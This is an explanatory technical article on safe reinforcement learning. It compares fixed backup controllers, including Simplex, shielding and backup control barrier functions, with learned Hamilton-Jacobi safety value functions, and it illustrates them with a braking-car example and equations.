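# Fixed Backup Controllers and Learned Safety Value Functions in Safe Reinforcement Learning

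## Safety filters, backup controllers and safety value functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that some events, such as a collision or a fall, never happen or happen only rarely, and a reward expresses this requirement poorly. The requirement matters most for cars, aircraft, drones and walking robots, where a single failure can kill someone or wreck the machine.

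One way to meet it is to leave the learned policy unchanged and put a safety filter between the policy and the machine. The filter checks each action that the task policy (the policy trained for reward) proposes, and replaces any action that could lead to a failure. Safety filters also work with a human in place of the task policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the ground-collision avoidance system that engineers added to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

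The roll and pull-up is a backup controller, a control rule that takes over when the filter rejects an action. Its designers fixed it in advance. A newer kind of filter uses a learned function that estimates, for any state, how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from then on. Both kinds of filter use the same few definitions.

### Two ways to state the requirement

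The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. Safety conventionally enters through a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost next to the reward. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward R(π) among those whose expected total cost C(π) stays within a budget b. (Both totals normally discount the future, so that later steps count for less.) Algorithms typically fold the budget into the objective, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

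min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost is penalized. It increases while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and decreases while the cost is below it.

Suppose that a car incurs a cost of 1 when it hits a wall, that the episode ends there, and that the budget is 0.01. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that crashes on one approach in a hundred satisfies the constraint. If faster driving earns more reward, the best policy will tend to use up the whole allowance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to the formulation on this ground: it can permit rare catastrophic failures on individual trajectories, a trajectory being one sequence of states that the system actually runs through. They keep the reward objective and replace the budget with an all-time constraint:

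Pr[the state stays outside the failure set at every time step] = 1

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Oh and colleagues point out that the all-time constraint is formally a limiting case of the budget, with the budget at exactly zero. In practice, going from a small budget to zero requires a different method. An algorithm that estimates expected cost from sampled episodes cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in a million, so something other than a sampled average has to rule failure out. The all-time constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. If gusts of wind have no upper limit, no policy keeps a drone in the air with probability one, and the designer must either assume a limit or accept some risk. For costs that add up, like wear or fuel, a budget seems more natural.

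### States that are collision-free and already lost

Designers describe the failure set with a constraint function g, a signed measure of the current distance to failure that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. A filter that only blocks actions whose next state has a negative g would fail, because by the time it blocked one there might be no safe action left to substitute. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. The action that makes failure unavoidable can also come well before the failure and look harmless. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues' *Data-Driven Safety Filters* opens with a car whose steering fails to match the curve for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the track, but it may already be unable to stay there.

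Whether a state is safe depends on what the system can still do from there, given its brakes, motors and momentum. A control-invariant set captures this because, from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system inside it. If the set contains no failure states, a system that starts in it can avoid failure forever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, stress the practical benefit of replacing a condition on all possible trajectories with one that can be checked state by state.

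It is easy to find some set of states in which a robot can stay safe forever, but hard to find a large one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of all collision-free positions in which a robot stands still, in a building where nothing else moves. The robot can stay in this set by never moving, but then it does no useful work. The largest such set is the maximal safe set, or viability kernel, which consists of every state from which some policy can guarantee that the robot never fails.

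The safety value function describes the maximal safe set with numbers. For a system without random disturbances its definition is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(s_t)], starting from s_0 = s

V(s) is the highest minimum of g that any policy can achieve along a trajectory starting from s. The trajectory includes s itself, so V(s) never exceeds g(s). V(s) is at least zero exactly when s is in the maximal safe set. The system can stay in this set by always taking the safest available action, which is the one that leads to the next state with the highest V. If disturbances act on the system, V is defined using the worst one at each step.

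Engineers can compute V numerically on a grid of states using a recursive equation called the safety Bellman equation, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and a walking robot has many more. For larger systems, engineers can approximate the safety value with a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate. Alternatively, they can give up the maximal safe set and use a smaller one that a known controller provably keeps the system inside.

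In the description that Wang and colleagues adopt, both kinds of safety filter have the same three parts: a backup controller, a monitor that judges the proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The monitor may use a rollout check, which simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller and accepts the action only if the simulated path is safe, or a value check, which accepts the action if the critic's output is high enough. To intervene, the filter may simply switch to the backup controller, which can make the machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set, or it may search for the action closest to the proposed one that still passes the check. A perfect filter would override only actions that immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set.

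Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter can be viewed as relying on a backup policy, even if its designers never wrote one down. In a filter built on V, the backup policy is to take the action with the highest value. On this view, the two approaches differ mainly in where the backup comes from and how anyone knows that it works.

### A braking car

To illustrate the difference, suppose a car drives straight towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Its filter has a fixed backup controller that brakes at 4 m/s², which the designers trusted the car to achieve on most roads. The state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and g equals d.

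A car that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s that makes 25 m with full braking and 50 m with the backup. The safest policy is to brake fully at once, and the closest the car then comes to the wall is

V(d, v) = d − v²/16

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of scenario, with a limit of 10 m/s², and also obtains the value as the lowest future distance under full braking. The set where V ≥ 0 is control-invariant. While the car brakes fully at 8 m/s², d shrinks by v metres per second, and the braking distance v²/16 shrinks at the same rate (2v × 8/16 = v). Their difference, V, stays constant, so if it starts at zero or above, it stays there until the car stops.

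The same calculation for the backup gives d − v²/8, the closest approach if the gentle braking starts now. A rollout check with this backup accepts an action only while that number stays at zero or above. At a steady 20 m/s the fixed filter therefore takes over 50 m from the wall, where a perfect filter would wait until 25 m. Over the 25 m between, the fixed filter refuses driving that is in fact safe. (A filter that runs ten times a second has to act up to 2 m earlier, since the car covers that much between two checks.)

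The fixed backup slows the car more than safety requires. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 5 seconds to stop at the wall if the backup starts braking 50 m away. The perfect filter lets the car continue for 1.25 seconds and then brakes for 2.5, so the car stops at the wall after 3.75 seconds. At 25 m from the wall, the perfect filter allows a speed of 20 m/s, while the fixed one allows about 14 m/s. The stretch that the fixed filter refuses unnecessarily grows with the square of the speed, from 6.25 m at 10 m/s to 56.25 m at 30 m/s.

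The gentle backup has the advantage of tolerating some loss of braking. If rain cuts the available braking to 6 m/s², the filter that waits until 25 m lets the car hit the wall at 10 m/s, while the fixed filter still stops it because its backup needs only 4 m/s². On ice that allows only 3 m/s², the fixed filter also fails, and its car hits the wall at 10 m/s. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which the braking efficiency is constant but unknown, within a known range.

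### Three meanings of "safety margin"

The literature uses "safety margin" for several quantities that differ in the car example. Oh and colleagues call g the safety margin function, so their margin is the current distance to failure. When the car is 60 m from the wall, this margin is 60 m at any speed.

In other papers, "margin" means the quantity that a monitor compares with a threshold. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines the "stopping margin" as the room that would be left if the car started braking now, and its filter starts to blend in braking when this margin falls below a threshold. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) similarly describes the monitor's output as a safety margin measurement. For the car at 60 m and 20 m/s, the room left under full braking is 35 m, which is its safety value.

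Wabersich and colleagues use "safety margin" in a third sense. They balance an inverted pendulum whose angle must stay within 0.3 radians, and prove safety for a simple linear controller. The proof covers only a small part of the permitted states, and they call the gap between the proven set and the limits an "overly large safety margin". Here the phrase describes a shortcoming of the filter, while in the other two uses it describes the state of the machine.

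From here on, g and "distance to failure" both mean the current distance, and "safety value" means the predicted closest approach. "Margin" means only how far above zero a predicted safety value must be before a filter accepts an action. "Conservatism" means refusing actions that are in fact safe, whether because of a large margin or a small proven set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a way to compare the conservatism of filters by finding the set of states in which each filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged and checking which set contains the other.

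Margin and conservatism are easy to confuse because adding a margin can make a filter more conservative. With a 25 m margin, a value check on the car would intervene 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the same distance as the fixed backup. At 10 m/s the value check is far more cautious than the backup (31.25 m against 12.5 m), and at 30 m/s it is less cautious (81.25 m against 112.5 m). This is because a constant margin adds the same distance at every speed, while a weak backup adds a distance that grows with the square of the speed. The backup is therefore better suited to guarding against poor brakes, and a constant margin to guarding against an error of a few metres in the measured distance.

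### What a guarantee can promise

The strongest guarantee covers every trajectory under a stated model. The designer assumes that each disturbance (wind, brake wear, modelling error) stays within known bounds, and proves that no disturbance within those bounds can push the system into the failure set. Hsu and colleagues argue that such a proof rules out a given class of failure for a given system under stated conditions, and they reject the complaint that it aims at absolute safety. They compare these conditions to the roads and weather in which makers of driverless cars specify that their vehicles may operate. In the wet-road example above, the car crashes because it can brake at only 6 m/s². The theorem remains true but does not apply, since it assumes braking of 8 m/s².

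A weaker guarantee allows failure with a stated probability δ. The bound may apply to the system's whole life, to a finite period, or to each time step separately. A per-step bound can sound much better than it is. If a car's controller takes ten steps a second and each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, about 97% of hours of driving will include at least one failure. Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees are suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the stakes are limited. They are wary of them for cars, because a statistical assessment may miss rare and extreme events that still determine whether the system is fit for use.

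Solving a constrained Markov decision process guarantees that the expected cost stays within the budget, but an individual trajectory can still exceed it. Methods that constrain the average cost per step over an infinite horizon have the same limitation, because a long safe stretch can offset the cost of a crash.

Finally, a filter may come with no guarantee beyond its measured performance. Hsu and colleagues put filters built on neural critics in this category by default, however useful the critics have been in practice, although some researchers have attached probabilistic guarantees to learned safety functions. Rao and colleagues prove that their method keeps the system safe once it has converged, under assumptions that include a finite set of states. Their experiments show near-zero violations at test time, but the proof doesn't cover them because they use neural approximations on continuous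 control tasks. Such measurements are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. A thousand crash-free approaches to the wall under the same conditions are still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, and they don't establish the crash rate under other conditions.

### Where the approaches part

A fixed backup controller tends to have a strong safety guarantee but be quite conservative, whereas a learned safety critic is meant to approximate the maximal safe set but starts with little or no guarantee. How much this tradeoff matters depends on facts the definitions don't specify.

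The filter's conservatism may not reduce task performance. If the car's destination lies 60 m short of the wall, the car never needs the 25 m that the filter refuses. Even on tasks where those 25 m would be useful, a task policy trained with the filter in place might learn to avoid them with little loss of performance. Whether this holds on realistic tasks is a question for theory and experiment. How much a learned critic can reduce the conservatism depends on its error. An estimate of V that is always right to within 2 m could run with a margin of 2 m and take over at 27 m instead of 50 m, but someone has to establish that error bound for the states the filter will actually meet.

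The comparison can also change over time, because brakes wear and driving data could show that the car reliably brakes at 6 m/s² rather than 4. An operator might then strengthen the backup or retrain the critic, if the safety guarantee can be maintained during the change. The example has also assumed that the car has exact values for d and v. A car that uses a camera to detect the wall has to estimate both, and an error in either affects both the rollout check and the value check.

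## The case for a fixed backup controller

With a fixed backup controller, engineers can prove a whole system safe by examining a small part of it. The task policy is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, which change with every round of training. The backup can be a linear controller, which multiplies the state by a short table of fixed numbers, and control theory has well-established methods for proving where such a controller takes a system. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, consider it an important benefit that the proof concerns the backup and assumes nothing about the structure of the task policy. The proof therefore covers a policy that still acts at random early in training, the finished policy and any later replacement.

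### From Simplex to model predictive shielding

Lui Sha described this arrangement as the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine while the state stays in a region from which a simple, verified controller could still recover. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the state nears the edge of that region. Sha was writing about conventional software too complex to verify fully, and learned policies have the same problem.

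Reinforcement-learning researchers adopted the idea and called it shielding. Control engineers developed a related method, the predictive safety filter, which computes a new backup plan at every step. It searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and which brings the system to a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe.

Model predictive shielding avoids this search by using a fixed backup. At each update, the filter simulates the task policy for one control interval and then the backup for a fixed time. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the base set (a small region that the system provably never leaves under a simple controller), the filter accepts the action. Otherwise it switches to the backup. The switch is safe because the last accepted check simulated the backup from that point. The system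 therefore stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe state and the simulation is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that model predictive shielding assumes a known, deterministic environment. A statistical version samples from a known random model instead, but it scales poorly when the required safety level is high.

Looking only one interval ahead can also make the filter refuse safe actions. Suppose a car reaches a level crossing while the train is still ten seconds away. The car could cross in two seconds, but if it started to cross and then braked, it would stop on the track. Model predictive shielding makes the car wait. A later method, gatekeeper, simulates the task policy for longer and checks whether the backup would succeed from any later point. It would find that braking beyond the track is safe and let the car cross. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* attributes this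 kind of conservatism to judging safety on the backup's path instead of the task policy's. It also proves that gatekeeper lets the task policy act wherever model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper has to predict the behavior of the task policy, and here the train, further into the future.

### The recoverable set

Of these filters, only the predictive filter can adjust the task policy's action. The others either run the action unchanged or replace it. The backup control barrier function can also adjust the action, but it derives the adjustment from a fixed backup controller.

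The designer starts with a base set and a controller for it. For a drone, the designer usually picks a resting state such as hovering, approximates the dynamics near it with linear equations, and designs a linear controller that returns the drone to it. A quadratic function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, decreases as the drone returns, so the drone never leaves a region where this function is below a fixed level. The designer lowers the level until the region contains no failure states and the controller never commands more than the motors can deliver inside it. The resulting region is a valid base set, but it is often tiny. For the car of the previous section, the base set consists of the states in which the car stands still without touching the wall.

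The method then enlarges the base set by simulation. Let φ(τ, s) be the state that the system reaches if the backup runs for τ seconds from state s, and let h be a function that is zero or positive exactly inside the base set. For a rollout of length T, the recoverable set is

R_T = { s : g(φ(τ, s)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h(φ(T, s)) ≥ 0 }

A state belongs to R_T if the backup controller keeps the system out of the failure set for T seconds and ends with it in the base set. The filter can check this by simulating the backup from the current state, without computing the whole set.

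*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the recoverable set is control-invariant. Suppose that s lies in R_T and that running the backup for θ seconds takes the system to a state s′.

1. From s, the backup brings the system into the base set by time T without a failure, and from then on the system never leaves the base set. The entire future path from s is therefore free of failures.
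2. The backup's path from s′ is the later part of the same path, so it is free of failures as well.
3. After another T seconds, the system is at φ(T + θ, s). It was already in the base set at time T, so it is still there.

The state s′ therefore satisfies both conditions for membership in R_T. Since θ was arbitrary, the backup never takes the system out of the recoverable set.

The recoverable set grows with T for the same reason. If the backup has the system in the base set after three seconds, the system is still there after five, so every state in R_3 is also in R_5. With T = 0, the recoverable set is just the base set. The car's backup brakes at 4 m/s², so it takes 5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. With a 3-second rollout, the filter would reject any speed above 12 m/s even on an empty road, because the simulated car would still be moving at the end. With a 5-second rollout, it accepts 20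 m/s if the wall is at least 50 m away. A longer rollout allows higher speeds but doesn't shorten the 50 m needed to stop from 20 m/s, which depends only on how hard the backup brakes.

Every state in the set also has a safe action within the actuators' limits, because the backup controller stays within those limits and its action provably keeps the system in R_T. A hand-drawn safe region may contain states where no action the motors can produce will keep the system inside.

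### Finding the nearest admissible action

A control barrier function is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. At every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the function from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge. If the controller always takes such an action, the function can approach zero but never becomes negative.

The distance g = d is usually not a control barrier function for the car. Braking changes the speed immediately, but it changes the distance only through the speed. If the car is one metre from the wall at 20 m/s, g falls by 20 m/s at that instant whatever the brakes do. The closest approach under the backup, m = d − v²/8, responds at once. When the car brakes at u m/s², m changes at the rate

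dm/dt = v(u/4 − 1)

At a steady 20 m/s, m falls by 20 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s² keeps it constant, and harder braking raises it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, a function built from a backup rollout always responds directly to the action, as m does.

Suppose the filter lets m fall by at most m metres per second. At 20 m/s, it does not intervene until m = 20, which is 70 m from the wall. If the car were still going at 20 m/s at 60 m, the filter would require it to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 m it would require 4 m/s². A filter that switches would do nothing until 50 m and then apply the full 4 m/s² at once, so the gradual version starts about 20 m earlier. If m were allowed to fall five times as fast, the gradual filter would first intervene at 54 m, but the braking would come on more abruptly.

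For a general system, the filter imposes the condition separately at each point of the rollout, which is at least as strict as imposing it on the closest approach. If the task policy proposes u_task, the filter solves

minimize |u − u_task|² over the permitted actions u, subject to

d/dt g(φ(τ, s)) ≥ −α(g(φ(τ, s))) for every τ from 0 to T

d/dt h(φ(T, s)) ≥ −α_h(h(φ(T, s)))

Here α and α_h are increasing functions that are zero at zero and set how fast each quantity may fall. The derivatives describe how the rollout would shift if the system took action u now. For dynamics of the form ds/dt = f(s) + M(s)u, the chain rule gives

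d/dt g(φ(τ, s)) = ∇g(φ(τ, s)) · ∂φ(τ, s)/∂s · (f(s) + M(s)u)

The middle factor measures how a small change in the present state alters the rollout τ seconds later, and the filter computes it during the simulation. Every constraint is linear in u because u appears linearly in the last factor and nowhere else. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

The backup's action satisfies the constraints if the designer chooses α and α_h suitably. When a point of the rollout touches the edge of the failure set, the backup cannot push it into the set, because the backup follows a safe path from every recoverable state. Away from the edge, a steep enough α permits whatever decrease the backup causes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) relies on this property to place such a quadratic program after a neural network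 and train the network through it.

Under this filter, the backup may never run. If a drone flies towards a wall at an angle, a filter that switches might send it back to its hovering point, while the quadratic program can cancel just the motion towards the wall and let the drone continue alongside it. Switching, however, needs only a simulator. It does not require derivatives of the rollout or dynamics that are linear in the action. The quadratic program also has the conservatism of the level-crossing example, because it still evaluates every action by what would happen if the backup took over.

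### What the proof assumes

The proof treats φ(τ, s) as the path the real machine would follow, so Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, the car may leave the recoverable set while every check still passes. A designer who knows a bound on the model error can simulate the backup under the worst-case error, but this shrinks the recoverable set. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method in this direction, starting from the same recoverable set.

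Goodall and Belardinelli replace the known model with one learned from data. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, and carry the uncertainty forward through the rollout. The filter accepts an action only if the backup would then return the system to the base set with probability at least 1 − ε_t. The sum of the tolerances ε_t over all steps bounds the total probability of failure. For example, keeping that total below 1% over 10,000 steps allows a tolerance of one in a million per step if it is split equally. The guarantee requires a calibrated model. It also still depends on a fixed backup, a linear controller assumed to keep the system in its base set under every permitted disturbance and sensor error.

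Without a certified base set, a collision-free rollout proves safety only until the rollout ends. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the filter simulates 3 seconds of braking at 4 m/s² without checking the final state. The simulated car covers 42 m without a collision, so the check passes, but the car ends 3 m from the wall, still moving at 8 m/s. It needs another 8 m to stop at the same rate, and 4 m even with its full braking of 8 m/s².

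Finding a base set can be difficult when a robot discovers its surroundings as it moves. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, note that a newly detected obstacle can invalidate a region the robot had considered safe. They therefore distinguish a backup policy, which leads to a certified base set, from a fallback policy, which only has to look safe over the length of the rollout. With fallback policies, their filter guarantees only that the simulated path is safe for the next few seconds under the current map.

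The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. If the car's speedometer reads 20 m/s when the true speed is 22 m/s, the filter calculates that the backup controller needs 50 m to stop the car, but it needs 60.5 m. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives guarantees that hold despite errors in this estimate.

The last assumption is that a system that is safe at the sampled times is also safe between them. A digital controller holds each action until its next update, so the system moves unsupervised in between. Yun and colleagues prove safety at the sampling instants, and also between them if the dynamics are smooth enough and the control rate is fast enough. The rollout has gaps too, because a computer checks only a finite number of points along it. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023), for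 example, shows that its backup keeps the state in the computed set at the sample times. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m between samples 0.1 seconds apart, far enough for the check to miss a lamp post. Requiring g to stay some distance above zero at every sample can close these gaps, but it makes the controller more conservative. Van Wijk and colleagues instead assume that the samples are close enough together.

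### Why the backup limits the set

The recoverable set excludes any state that this backup could not save, even if the best possible driver could. Chen and colleagues compared recoverable sets with safe sets computed by other methods, and found that a good backup's recoverable set comes close to the maximal safe set in many practical problems. Good backups are hard to find, however. According to Yun and colleagues, hand-designed linear controllers are easy to certify but typically recover only a small part of the maximal safe set.

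Van Wijk and colleagues use the example of a mass that moves along a line under a limited force and has to stay between two points to explain the problem. Their backup is a linear controller that pushes the mass back towards the centre. To certify the base set, they need the controller to stay within the force limit everywhere in that set, so its gains (the factors that turn displacement and speed into force) have to be fairly low. Low gains also make the controller slow to recover the mass from further away, so the recoverable set is small.

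They use separate controllers for the two jobs. The certified backup still runs inside the base set, while a stronger expanding controller drives the system towards that set from outside. A smooth function blends the two controllers near the boundary. The invariance proof still works because it only requires that the system never leave the base set once inside. The expanding controller needs no certificate of its own. If it is badly chosen, the expanded set may shrink back to the base set, but the filter remains safe.

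For the mass, one expanding controller used gains 30 times those of the backup, and another approximated the fastest possible return to the centre. Both produced recoverable sets that contain the original one and are visibly larger in the plots. In a simulated drone landing between two walls, the standard filter kept the drone far from its landing point because the backup couldn't bring it back from there in time. With a separate expanding controller, the drone got much closer, but it landed only when the filter could also adjust that controller's gains during the flight. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) also enlarges the set during operation.

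### Combining backups and synthesizing larger base sets

One fixed backup may work well in some situations and poorly in others. If a road suddenly becomes slippery, braking may no longer stop a car before an obstacle, but swerving would still avoid it. Kim and colleagues therefore give the filter a library of policies and simulate them all in parallel. The filter discards those whose rollouts would fail or leave no admissible action. It then selects the remaining policy that permits the largest range of actions and solves a single quadratic program for it. A state counts as safe over the rollout if any policy in the library can handle it, so adding a policy never shrinks the set of safe states.

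They tested the method in five simulation studies, including highway driving with abrupt changes in friction and a drone with 12 state variables flying among moving obstacles. It failed less often than the filters they compared it with, including single-policy and multiple-backup designs, and took milliseconds to compute on average. They also ran it on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a real drone avoiding virtual obstacles. The guarantee extends beyond the end of the rollout only if the policies in the library are certified backups.

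*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk et al., 2026) combines certified sets more directly. The union of several control-invariant sets is control-invariant, since any state in the union belongs to at least one set whose controller can keep the system there. However, a quadratic program that imposed the constraints of all the sets at once would confine the system to their overlap. *SafeSpace* adds a variable that relaxes a set's constraints when another set offers more room, so the system can leave one set while it is safely inside another. The method assumes that where sets overlap, a single action can satisfy all the relevant constraints. Without this assumption, the union would still be control-invariant, but the quadratic program might have no solution.

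In one simulation, a satellite has to keep its heat shield within 80° of a fixed direction while its task controller tries to follow the edge of that range. One of five backup controllers turns the shield to the centre of the range, and the other four turn it to points halfway to the limit, each in a different direction. A filter combining all five let the satellite reach the edge safely, which it could not do with a single backup.

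Their other example is a spacecraft near the asteroid Bennu. Its thrusters can accelerate it by only 0.00025 m/s². It has to avoid a debris field, stay within 1,225 m of the asteroid's centre and follow an elliptical orbit as closely as it can. The four backup controllers each steer it to a different circular orbit, and each rollout covers 5,000 seconds. Ong and colleagues compared four filters, which used either one base set or several, with or without enlarging them by rollout. All four kept the spacecraft safe. With a single base set and no rollout, it couldn't get near the desired orbit. With several enlarged sets, it could follow the orbit for a significant part of the mission.

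Another approach is to compute a larger base set before deployment. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from an existing base set and search for a controller that can safely bring the system into it from a larger region within a fixed time. They describe the region by a polynomial that also depends on time, and require that

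- the region contains the old base set and no failure states at the start,
- the system stays inside the region as it changes over time,
- the region lies inside the old base set at the end,
- the region never extends beyond its starting outline,
- the controller respects the actuator limits throughout.

Under these conditions, the starting region is itself a valid base set, because the system stays inside the region until it reaches the old base set and then remains in that set. To verify the conditions without testing states one by one, the solver rewrites each condition as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squared polynomials, which can never be negative.

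Chun and colleagues first applied the method to a mass moving towards a barrier with a maximum acceleration of 1 in either direction. The method noticeably enlarged the recoverable set, and the filter intervened later. Their definitions imply that, at a speed of 1 towards the barrier, the original base set begins 4 units away and a 2-second rollout reduces this to 2, while full braking needs only 0.5. But the original backup already brakes fully, and a 3.5-second rollout would also have reached 0.5 at this speed. A longer rollout could therefore have replaced much of the synthesis in this example.

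The other example is the sideways motion of a drone, with four state variables. The original backup is an ordinary linear controller, so a longer rollout is less certain to help. The recoverable set again became noticeably larger, but the task controller remained in control only slightly longer. The method requires polynomial dynamics, so Chun and colleagues replaced the sine of the drone's tilt with a cubic approximation. The error is tiny at the permitted angles of up to 15°, although a strict proof for the real drone would have to account for it. The search may also stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

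The published evidence for all three enlargement methods that start from certified sets (separate expanding controllers, unions and polynomial synthesis) consists of plotted sets and simulated trajectories, without measured volumes. It shows that the standard recoverable set can be smaller than necessary, but it is little help in predicting how much the set would grow on another machine. Polynomial synthesis becomes harder as the number of state variables grows, and Chun and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. For a drone with ten state variables, Yun and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the part of the backup controller that steers towards the base set.

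## The case for a learned safety value function

A filter with a fixed backup blocks any action from which that backup could not keep the system safe, even if another controller could. A filter that used the exact safety value V would block only actions after which no controller could keep the system safe. Researchers who train safety critics hope to approximate V with a neural network, without designing a backup or writing down the machine's equations of motion.

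Another reason to learn V is to handle systems that are too large for computing it on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables already require 10¹² values. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and would need at least 10¹¹⁶ values. A neural network doesn't store a value for every grid point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learned safety values by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), lists results for states with up to 112 dimensions, based on lidar distance readings.

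The approach still needs a constraint function g and many recorded transitions, including failures, which usually come from a simulator. The simulator contains a model of the machine, but the learning algorithm only has to run the simulator.

### From reachability to a Bellman equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the part of control theory that computes V. It starts by splitting the future in two. Suppose the system moves from state s to state s_τ in a short time τ. The lowest g on its whole path occurs either during that time or later. If the system acts as safely as possible from s_τ on, the lowest later value is V(s_τ). Therefore

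V(s) = max over policies of min{ lowest g between times 0 and τ, V(s_τ) }

For a controller that acts in discrete steps, with s′ as the next state, this becomes the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

In continuous time, τ shrinks to zero and the result is a differential equation. For dynamics of the form ds/dt = f(s) + M(s)u it reads

min{ g(s) − V(s), max over u of ∇V(s) · (f(s) + M(s)u) } = 0

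The first term is zero when the present moment is the worst one on the safest path. Otherwise the second term is zero, so the safest action keeps V constant and no action can raise it. In the braking car example, the safety value is d − v²/16, and braking at u m/s² changes it at the rate v(u/8 − 1). This rate is zero at the full 8 m/s² and negative for any weaker braking.

A filter has to judge actions, and without a model it cannot work out which state an action leads to. The critic therefore takes the action as a second input:

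Q(s, a) = min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Q(s, a) is the lowest value of g along the path if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) over all actions.

### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement-learning algorithms solve a Bellman equation by repeatedly inserting the current estimate on the right-hand side and using the result as the new estimate. For a discounted total reward, each update multiplies the largest gap between any two estimates by at most the discount factor. Such an update is called a contraction, and it guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution and that the estimates converge to it from any starting point.

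The safety Bellman equation can have many solutions. Suppose a car is parked 10 m from the wall with its engine off, so its state does not change. The equation is then V = min{10, V}, which every number up to 10 satisfies. If an untrained network outputs −3 for this state, the updates will never change that value, and the filter will treat the parked car as unable to avoid a crash.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

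V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Taking a minimum with g, or a maximum over actions, never widens the gap between two estimates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the update is a contraction. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this for the version with actions. For the parked car, only V = 10 now satisfies the equation. With γ = 0.9, an estimate of −3 rises to −1.7 after one round and to about 5.5 after ten.

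Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The discounted solution approaches V as γ approaches 1, so designers usually start training with a lower γ and raise it gradually. At any γ below 1, this solution lies at or above V and can therefore classify an unsafe state as safe, whereas the wrong solutions of the undiscounted equation all lie below V. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that other ways of discounting lead to different value functions and updates.

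Learning can also be slow, because each update carries information back by only one step. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, the critic needs a chain of 50 updates before its estimate at the moment of the push reflects the fall. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, therefore look ahead a random number of steps n and take the worst safety signal on the recorded path over those steps. With their preferred setting, n averages about 100 if the recording is long enough. The target also includes the critic's estimate for the state after n steps, but only with probability 0.99ⁿ, which makes the update a contraction without discounting g.

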